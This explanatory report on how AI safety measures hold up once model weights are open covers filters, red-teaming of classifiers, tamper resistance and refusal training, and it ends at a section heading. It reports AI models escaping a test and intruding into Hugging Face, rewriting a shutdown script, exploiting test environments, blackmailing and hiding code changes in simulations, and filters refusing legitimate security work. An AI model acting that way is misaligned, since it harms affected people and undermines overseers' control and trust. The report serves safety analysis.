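# AI safety measures that still work when model weights are open

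## What changes when a model's weights are released

AI safety measures are methods that developers, governments and other organizations use to try to keep AI models from causing harm. A developer can put a filter in front of a model, train the model to decline dangerous requests, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or test it before release. Others can secure the computer networks and laboratories that someone misusing the model would target. Many of these measures were developed for models that stay on their developer's servers. Anyone can now download, run and alter a growing number of capable models, which removes much of the usual protection, though how much depends on exactly what the developer has released.

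### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called *weights*. To answer a question, the program turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a likely next piece of text. It then repeats the calculation for the piece after that. The program is ordinary, and the model's knowledge and behavior are contained in the weights.

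A model's weights are produced by training. They begin as random numbers. The program tries to predict text that people have written, and after each batch of attempts an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly in whichever direction would have improved the predictions. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts and published in February 2026. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, because they are stored as a file. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights, according to the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. At one byte per weight, that makes about 750 gigabytes, which takes a couple of hours to download on a fast connection. Running a model of that size takes specialized hardware, but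 *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that other downloadable models are small enough to run on a personal device.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and their customers use it to adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language, for example. Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model on examples of an assistant complying with requests it should decline. *Tampering* is any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens a safeguard or adds a harmful ability, including this kind of fine-tuning.

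Many AI users never have the model's weights. They have *hosted access*, which means they send text through a chat application to a server that runs the model and sends text back. Other software can do the same through an application programming interface (API). The developer of a *closed-weight model* keeps the weights, so others can use the model only through such a service. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*. People often call these models "open source", but Hall (2026) notes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that this shorthand is imprecise, since the developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves. This matters little for misuse, because anyone who has the weights can run and change the model without seeing the data.

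### From internal use to full download

Developers can release a model to different degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted five years of models into six levels, from systems that nobody outside the company can access to systems published with all their data and code. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy because there are options in between.

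The most closed form of access is internal use, where only the developer's staff run the model and outsiders may not know that it exists. Hosted access through an application is more open, but users can do little beyond asking questions and reading answers. An API lets them build the model into their own products and study it more systematically, while the developer can still track activity and limit the rate of requests. Some developers also offer fine-tuning over an API, where the customer sends examples and the developer's server trains the model and keeps the altered weights. Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs such a service, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness, since customers can train the model with their own data and methods. It also argues that the risks are lower than those of releasing the weights, because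 the provider can still monitor use, keep its guardrails and cut a customer off. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it concedes that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than plain questions and answers do.

At any of these steps, the developer can limit access to people or organizations it has vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models with the strongest hacking skills, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Vetting works much less well when the developer shares the weights themselves, because an approved researcher can pass them to an unapproved one. For this reason, Solaiman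 treats gated downloads as a barrier to sharing that no developer should rely on.

The most open forms of release are public download of the weights alone and of the weights together with the training data and code. Releasing the weights differs from more restricted forms of access because the developer cannot reverse it. A company can close an application, tighten an API or drop a customer the same day, but it cannot take back weights that others have downloaded. Reversible arrangements are usually called *structured access*, a term from Shevlane. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes structured access as controlled interfaces through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

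### Publication, theft and imitation

Developers mostly discuss openness as their own decision, and they do choose whether to publish a model's weights, but the weights can become public earlier than they intended. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model for a while before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, as Solaiman recounts.

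If a model's weights are stolen, its developer no longer gets to decide whether to release them. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a case of stolen model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It also cites research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and well-resourced attackers, and it expects some of the necessary protections, such as secure hardware supply chains, to take years to put in place. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a thief can copy the weights while leaving the original in place and has no reason to announce it. Theft may also be worse than publication for a given model. A company that plans to publish the weights can first try to make them harder to misuse, but one that never meant to publish may have relied on protections that run on its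 servers, which don't apply to a stolen copy.

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without anyone copying its weights. Companies routinely and legitimately do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it also works on a competitor's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these developers and supports export controls against China, and its accusation rests largely on its own account records. The US government has since taken the same view. CyberScoop reported that a joint advisory from three security agencies describes such campaigns as the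 core of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

It is less certain how closely the copies match the originals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios as saying only that they "appear to match" American models at a fraction of the cost. For safety, it matters more that the copies can lack the original model's protections. The teacher's filters stay on the teacher's server. Its habit of declining dangerous requests lies in its weights, and the student acquires that habit only if the student's developer wants it to. Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep such protections. A developer can therefore keep its weights secure and unpublished and still see much of what its model can do appear in an open-weight model.

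### What the developer gives up

While a model runs on the developer's server, the developer can monitor its use, identify its users, and repair or withdraw it. In Anthropic's distillation case, staff noticed synchronized traffic and shared payment methods, traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still going on. The case also shows the limits of hosting, since a single reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, another took its place. When someone runs a downloaded copy on rented machines, the developer gets no traffic or payment records from it.

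After release, the developer has roughly the same information about how a model is used as everyone else. For example, the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face listed 410,074 downloads in one month, three fine-tuned versions, and 37 quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. A download may come from a hospital, a criminal or an automated script, and one downloaded copy may serve ten thousand people. The page doesn't count versions that people keep private. When Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified it.

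Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer repair or withdraw every copy, as two OpenAI releases illustrate. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. If gpt-oss had shown a similar fault, they note, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked people to switch. Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual misusers, but determined ones will still find a copy.

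Releasing a model's weights lets people outside the company examine the model, adapt it and keep their data on their own machines. Some of this work is safety research. Thinking Machines points out that researchers know how shallow the usual training against harmful requests is only because they could take open models apart. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that opening some models' weights could enable acute misuse, and that keeping others closed could hinder open science or concentrate power.

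### Four tests for a safety measure

Since a model may end up open by decision, by theft or by imitation, it's worth asking the same things of every measure before relying on it:

1. Where does it run?
2. Can a holder of the weights undo it, and at what cost?
3. Does that holder want to undo it?
4. Does it help if other developers do not adopt it?

A *hosted safeguard*, such as a filter, a monitor or an account check, runs on the server around the model, while a *built-in safeguard* is part of the weights and is included in every copy. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is worthwhile, but users can choose not to run it. Open-weight models can still be hosted. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla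 figures cited by Hall. Whoever runs the servers behind such a service can filter and monitor use, but a user who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another host or run the model themselves.

No known method makes a model's built-in safeguards impossible to undo. Casper and colleagues say that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make doing so burdensome enough. *Tamper resistance* measures how much computing, data and skill it takes. Once somebody has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, others only need to download it. Thousands of text models with their safeguards removed are already in circulation.

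People who hold a model's weights differ in whether they want to undo its safeguards and whether they can. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor a reason to try. Others have legitimate reasons to want a safeguard removed. In the summer of 2026, after an intruder got into Hugging Face's systems, the company asked commercial American models to help analyze the malicious code. The models refused some of the requests on safety grounds, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Some people also undo safeguards by accident. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a well-behaved model on harmless data can bring out harmful behavior.

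A safety team works only on its own model, so it can easily overlook what other developers' models will do. If a company stops its model from helping with an attack and a competitor's model helps anyway, the company has kept its own product out of the incident, which it has good reasons to want, but it may not have made the attack any less likely. Repairing the software under attack protects it in a way that a filter can't, because the repair works whichever model an attacker uses, and even if they use none.

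### Three kinds of harm

The answers also depend on the kind of harm. One kind is deliberate misuse, where a person wants the harmful result. For example, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Another kind is an accident in ordinary use, such as GPT-4o's encouragement of self-harm, which neither OpenAI nor the users had asked for. A third kind comes from a model pursuing aims that its users did not choose. The intruder at Hugging Face, an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test, is an example.

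When someone deliberately misuses an open-weight model, safeguards have to work against the person who holds the weights. That person can simply turn some safeguards off, and those built into the model help only to the extent that they are hard to remove.

People who hold a model's weights generally want safeguards against accidents to work. A clinic that downloads a model to summarize medical notes does not want invented dosages, and it can run filters and checks on its own server. But releasing the weights shifts that work to whoever runs the model, and they may do it badly or never hear that a better version exists. Safeguards therefore prevent more accidents if they survive ordinary fine-tuning and are on by default, and if fixes reach the people who need them. A built-in safeguard that a determined attacker could remove in an afternoon may still prevent many accidents.

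Unchosen aims resemble accidents in that almost nobody who runs a model wants it to act against them. A monitor that watches for such behavior can therefore work on a downloaded model, if the operator installs it. But the harm may fall on someone else, as it did at Hugging Face, and one careless operator among thousands may be enough to cause it. The Hugging Face incident happened during the developer's own testing. Keeping weights closed doesn't prevent harm that begins inside the company, so measures against unchosen aims have to work there first, whether or not the weights are later released.

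### The cheapest route

For deliberate misuse, two of the tests combine into a simple rule. An attacker who wants a certain result can undo the safeguard on a protected model, use another model with the same ability, or do without AI. A sensible attacker takes whichever is cheapest:

attacker's cost = the smallest of (undoing the safeguard, using another model, doing without AI)

Suppose undoing the safeguard costs $5,000, using an unprotected rival model for the same job costs $800 including setup, and doing the job without AI takes $20,000 worth of time and expert help. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of running the protected model.

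| Situation | Undoing the safeguard | Using the rival | Doing without AI | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard on either model | $0 | $800 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Safeguard on one model | $5,000 | $800 | $20,000 | $800 |
| The same safeguard, ten times harder to undo | $50,000 | $800 | $20,000 | $800 |
| Original safeguard on both models | $5,000 | $5,800 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Stronger safeguard on both models | $50,000 | $50,800 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

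Raising the cost of undoing the safeguard from $5,000 to $50,000 adds no protection while the rival model is unprotected, because the attacker can use the rival for $800. The original safeguard did raise the attacker's cost from nothing to $800, but a safeguard that cost $800 to undo would have done the same. The extra strength starts to matter when the rival's developer adopts a safeguard too. Even then, the cost of doing the job without AI limits the benefit, since the attacker will switch to that method once it is cheaper. Only defenses outside the model can raise the cost of working without AI.

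The rule also applies to hosted safeguards, with the difficulty of getting past the filter replacing the difficulty of fine-tuning. The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica made roughly this argument when he told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities. The argument is sound where a comparable model exists. Where none does, attackers can't switch to another model and have to get past the safeguard. In hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, so a new leading model has a short period without an open-weight equivalent. A model is comparable only if it has the ability that the particular attack needs. One that is nearly as good on a benchmark may be useless for one attack and sufficient for another.

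The formula also simplifies how real attackers behave. The difficulty of a route depends partly on an attacker's skill, patience and risk of getting caught, which differ from person to person. Many attackers don't know which route is easiest. A modest obstacle can stop someone who acts on impulse even when a route without one is a few searches away, so the formula describes determined attackers best.

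A more serious problem arises when every developer applies the rule to itself. The rule closely resembles *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Thinking Machines used that standard for its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and concluded that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. That may well be right. But in the invented example, each of two developers could point to the other's unprotected model, correctly conclude that its own safeguard would add at most $800, and leave it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can greatly increase total risk. The rule measures what one developer's safeguard adds today if everyone else's behavior stays fixed, but a government, or a group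 of developers acting together, can treat the rival's $800 as something to change.

For each of the main measures, one question matters most:

| Measure | Question it must answer |
|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring and account checks on the server | Does the person who intends harm still have to go through that server? |
| Training a model to refuse and to behave well | How much survives fine-tuning, both by people who want it gone and by people who don't? |
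| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data | What does it cost a holder of the weights to put the knowledge back? |
| Unlearning and other training that resists tampering | Does undoing it cost more than the attacker's next-cheapest route? |
| Research into how models work inside | Can people use the findings on models whose developers took no part? |
| Monitors that read a model's internal activity | Who runs the monitor, and does that person want it on? |
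| Tests before release | Do they cover what a determined holder could later turn the model into? |
| Security against theft, and delay before publication | How long before another model offers the same ability? |
| Defenses outside the model | Do they work whatever model the attacker holds? |

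## Filters, monitoring and account checks on the server

The leading American developers now check on the server who is making each request, what they ask for and what the model writes back. These checks don't apply when a person downloads a model and runs it themselves, but companies that host open-weight models for others can run the same checks.

### One request through a hosted system

Suppose a pharmacologist asks Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, how a component of snake venom lowers blood pressure. Scientists developed the heart drug captopril from such components, so the question is ordinary in medicine. It also falls under toxicology, which Anthropic treats as *dual-use*, meaning the same knowledge can help a doctor or a poisoner.

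The provider first checks the account. Fable 5 users must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Providers also reserve some abilities for people they have vetted. Anthropic runs a verification program that gives life scientists access to models with looser biology safeguards. At the US government's request, OpenAI at first gave only a small group of trusted partners access to GPT-5.6, and it told the government who they were.

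An input filter then checks the question before it reaches the model. The filter is a *classifier*, a smaller AI model that sorts text into what the provider allows and what it doesn't. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff write a list of rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, develop training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on those. If the classifier flags a question, the question goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, instead of Fable 5. The classifier would probably flag the pharmacologist's question.

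If the question passes, the model starts to answer, though it may still decline because of its training. More checks run as it writes. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 has classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, and when they flag a problem, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether to continue. An output filter also checks the text. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower model then assesses whether the answer breaks OpenAI's policy.

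Some misuse shows up only later, across many conversations. OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" as a separate layer, and this kind of review can find patterns like the synchronized traffic that exposed the distillation campaigns against Anthropic. The provider can then suspend the accounts. If it discovers a hole in a filter, it can patch the filter for every user at once. It can also make probing the filters expensive. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

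### How well the classifiers work

A filter has to stop attackers without blocking too many ordinary users or costing too much to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on its current method, reported that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These increases were large enough to discourage companies from using the method widely.

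Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced them. Anthropic's first system judged questions and answers separately, and it missed some exchanges that were harmful only when read together. The new filter reads each answer alongside its question. That works better but costs more, so the researchers put a cheap filter in front of it, which checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. In one version, the cheap filter cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. Compared with running the expensive filter on everything, the cost is

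1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43

The final version replaces the low-compute filter with a check on the model's internal activity. This check needs almost no extra compute because it uses numbers the model has already calculated.

Anthropic paid people to attack each system by looking for a single approach that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an approach as a high-risk flaw if it got more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

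| System | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal check, then expensive filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

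The final system flagged one request in 2,000 during a month of real traffic, and some of those flags were presumably correct. If the first system in the table cost about as much as the one in the 2025 paper, the final one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found an approach that worked on all eight questions.

The savings are clearer than the gain in robustness. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four flaws on average. Even if the new system were no better, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the paid program found universal methods of defeating the third system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than a comparison with the 2025 paper suggests, since the older design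 refused only 0.073% of traffic in the new tests.

Attackers who get past a filter often end up with a less capable model. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one evasion technique and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between those two results because it suggests that attackers could look for techniques that weaken the model less.

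How many harmless requests a filter blocks depends heavily on how strict the company makes it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. In August 2026 it introduced a retrained classifier that, in its own testing, sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* reports that more than 1,000 hours of outside attacks before launch produced no universal way around the filters, and that the fallback rate was below 5%. That could be up to a hundred times the 0.05% in the earlier paper, which covered a much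 narrower set of topics.

Strict filters on hosted models also hinder safety and security work, and the stricter they become, the more reason legitimate users have to run open-weight models. Several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the filters refused or redirected their test questions. After its 2026 break-in, Hugging Face ran into refusals while reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The company now recommends that hosts keep their safeguards and that security teams have their own vetted model ready for work that hosted models reject.

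Even if nobody gets past the filter on a leading model, it protects less as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating how serious it is when someone gets around a model's hacking safeguards, starting from how far the result takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. An evasion that let a model discover Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same evasion would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

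### One model with and without its guardrails

Most evidence about hosted safeguards comes from closed models, which outsiders can't test with the safeguards off. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, recently tested a Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, with and without them. DeepSeek released the model in August 2026 and paid for the evaluation. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026) states that the consultancy designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two had agreed on the fee in advance, whatever the outcome. DeepSeek did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

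The evaluation covered hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports 36 tests: 16 of what the model can do, 13 of how it tends to behave, and 7 of how well it resists attacks. Concordia AI ran these as *black-box* tests, using an API without looking inside the model. It tested the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with an earlier version from April, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

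In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. It could help a user find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and may help users troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA sequences. Its chemistry knowledge was substantial but did not match that of the strongest model in the comparison. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoided persuasion on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor, but less often than the other models. It showed little ability to copy or improve itself.

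In tests where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the guardrails reduced how often it rewrote the shutdown script from 40% of relevant cases to 12%. When testers tried to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The smallest gain was less than half the smallest fall, so in at least one area the guardrails did not make up the whole loss. With them on, the model was about as safe as comparable open-weight models, or safer.

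The shutdown figures are less reliable than they look. Concordia AI warns that the model often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle to solve. Either could distort both percentages, but the difference between them is more reliable than either one if the model recognized the test about equally often in both conditions. In some tests, the model also searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the testing environment instead of solving the problem.

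The results without guardrails probably understate the risk of deliberate misuse, because they describe the model as DeepSeek published it, and a person who holds the weights can also fine-tune it. They are more accurate for an ordinary business running the model on its own servers, and they are a good reason for it to install guardrails, which it can do without DeepSeek's help.

### After release

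OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update in 2025 because it ran every copy. Anthropic took all of Fable 5 out of service and later redeployed it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 both as a download and through Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. If the model had turned out to be dangerous, Microsoft could have stopped serving it to Azure customers the same day, but the downloaded copies would have kept running. That independence is the main attraction for some users. The same paper points out that a government can run gpt-oss on a classified network with no internet connection, without a relationship with OpenAI or any usage policy to negotiate.

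How much control remains therefore depends partly on how many people use hosted copies, and nobody seems to have a good estimate. On August 25, 2026, open-weight models handled 54% of the text passing through a gateway run by the American company Vercel, which connects software to many different models. This was down from a record 62% three days earlier. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported these figures in *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026), a Korean-language article that cites media reports. Along with the OpenRouter rankings, they show that a lot of open-weight use is hosted. They don't show what proportion is hosted, because a gateway doesn't record the use of models that people run on their own machines, and download counts don't show it either.

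A host can do nearly everything the original developer could, including suspending customers and replacing a model with a safer version. Because it has the weights, it can also check the model's internal activity. It can set its own terms as well. For example, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page offers the model as a trial service under NVIDIA's terms, although DeepSeek published it under the MIT license, which lets people use and change it almost freely.

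Hosts may not be legally required to take these measures, because the best-known AI rules apply to training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed these thresholds and a comparable British code and found that none of them imposes a duty for running a model. Hosts still have to obey general laws and their own contracts, but they don't take on a developer's obligations under the thresholds just by serving the model.

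Some researchers want governments to require cloud companies to verify customers who use large amounts of computing for AI, as banks verify theirs. Ansari thinks the idea could extend to companies that host models. A customer training a model rents a great deal of computing for weeks or months and is easy to identify, but a hosting company may receive millions of small requests, many from other software. To judge those requests, the company has to read what people write, which intrudes on their privacy much more than recording that a customer rented some chips.

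Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. The ratings rely on documents from four companies and largely on one person's judgment, though a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. Ansari also assumed that the host cooperates and that the user has low or medium skill. No method was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning defeats controls inside the model but can leave the host's filters and account checks in place, which is an advantage of hosting a model over letting users download it.

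One company's filters do little to stop an attacker who can use the same model unfiltered through a competitor. If all the major hosts filtered, attackers would have to find an obscure host or run the model themselves. Running a model with hundreds of billions of weights requires buying or renting specialized machines. A company that rents out such machines knows who is paying but normally doesn't see the conversations, so it can do less to prevent misuse than a company that serves the model. An attacker needs neither company to run a model that fits on a laptop. Hosts can therefore do the most about misuse of the largest open-weight models, which are usually also the most capable, but they can do less as developers fit similar abilities into smaller models.

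### Working out which model someone is running

A host that applies different rules to different models has to know which model it is serving. That is easy when the host picks the models, but some customers upload their own, perhaps a renamed version of a model whose safeguards somebody has removed. Someone investigating an incident may also have trouble identifying the model involved. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to establish a model's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and how people have changed it since.

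A developer can put a *watermark* in a model before releasing it. Some watermarks depend on the software that turns the model's calculations into text, and anyone running the model can switch them off. Others are in the weights: the developer might train the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to the weights that an inspection can detect. These are harder to remove, but fine-tuning, merging two models or storing the weights less precisely can still make some of them undetectable, and people routinely do all three for innocent reasons. A watermark may also disappear when someone distills the model into a new one.

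Investigators can also compare the weights of two models to check whether they are related. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained independently should have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model still resembles the one it came from. Researchers have used these resemblances to reconstruct family trees of models and have devised statistical tests of whether two models share an ancestor. The original developer doesn't need to have planned for this. A single comparison takes little compute, but mapping everything on Hugging Face would take millions of them, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving each day. Current methods also have trouble with models that combine several parents, distilled models, and deliberate attempts to hide a model's origins.

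*Proof of training* lets a developer use cryptography to show how it trained a model while keeping the training data secret. The developer could prove, for example, that it left out a certain kind of dangerous material. That would help a hospital or a government decide whether to trust a model that has passed through several companies. At present, the method requires far too much computation for models trained on trillions of pieces of data, and it can confirm only simple facts about the training process. Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful for safety in niche applications at best.

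Identifying a model can help a host enforce its rules, help a site such as Hugging Face find copies of a model it has banned, and help investigators trace harm back to a particular release. But even a perfect identification doesn't stop a model from running on someone's private machine. A false match could also cut off an innocent customer's service, so hosts have to account for error rates before they act on a result. Developers have so far done little to help hosts identify models. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025 and found no mention of any of these identification methods.

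## Training a model to refuse and to behave well

People who download a model don't get the developer's filters, but they do get the behavior the developer trained into it, such as refusing to help build a bomb and, more broadly, being honest and accepting correction. This training is close to worthless against a determined criminal, because anyone with the weights can train it away. Many people conclude that it is worthless for all open models, but it still has value for most other people who run them.

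### How developers train conduct

A model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. After this stage, the model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant in later stages, together called *post-training*, where they also do most of their safety training.

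The simplest method is to show the model examples. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, and for a harmful request the good answer is a refusal. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a model often learns to respond safely to about 95% of harmful requests when only about 5% of its examples are refusals. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(next piece of the answer, given the request and the answer so far)

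Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the piece in the example, and the sum runs over the whole answer. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The formula doesn't measure whether the model still contains the information needed to build the bomb.

Models trained on example refusals can pick up superficial cues. They may decline "Where can I shoot a good photo?" because it resembles "How do I shoot someone?" Kim and Kim (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026) trace such mistakes to stock phrases in the example refusals. When they trained models only on explanations of why a request was harmful, false refusals fell and safety stayed about the same.

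Developers can also use *preference comparisons*, in which they mark the better of two answers and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports an experiment that replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations about subjects such as medicine and law, and rewarded traits like honesty and caution. On 44 of 53 separate tests of its behavior, the model did better than one trained with the same amount of computing. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant improvement on any of the representative tests the researchers checked.

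Some developers also train a model on a written set of principles it should follow, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up similar opportunities reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

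Training a model on the reasons for a behavior may help because examples alone leave open what it should learn from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained one copy of a small model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable art and transportation, while the second favored pro-American political positions. The same method, with documents about accepting replacement and shutdown, cut the rate of harmful actions in simulated office work from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another.

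### What a holder of the weights can undo

Training a model to refuse and to behave well changes what it tends to do much more than what it can do. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusals inside several small models. The models lost their resistance to harmful requests, but their scores on tests of general ability didn't change.

Refusal training is a weak defense against deliberate misuse of an open-weight model, because someone can easily remove the refusals and keep the model's abilities.

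Most people who run a model don't want to do that, and the training shapes how their copies behave too. If a pharmacy uses a downloaded model to answer customers' questions, the model's trained caution about doses works even without an internet connection. Training also covers harms the pharmacy might never think to guard against, such as blackmail by a model that reads its email. But the training is still incomplete. Since reducing the original blackmail problem, Anthropic has described AI agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript in simulated work.

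### Losing safety by accident

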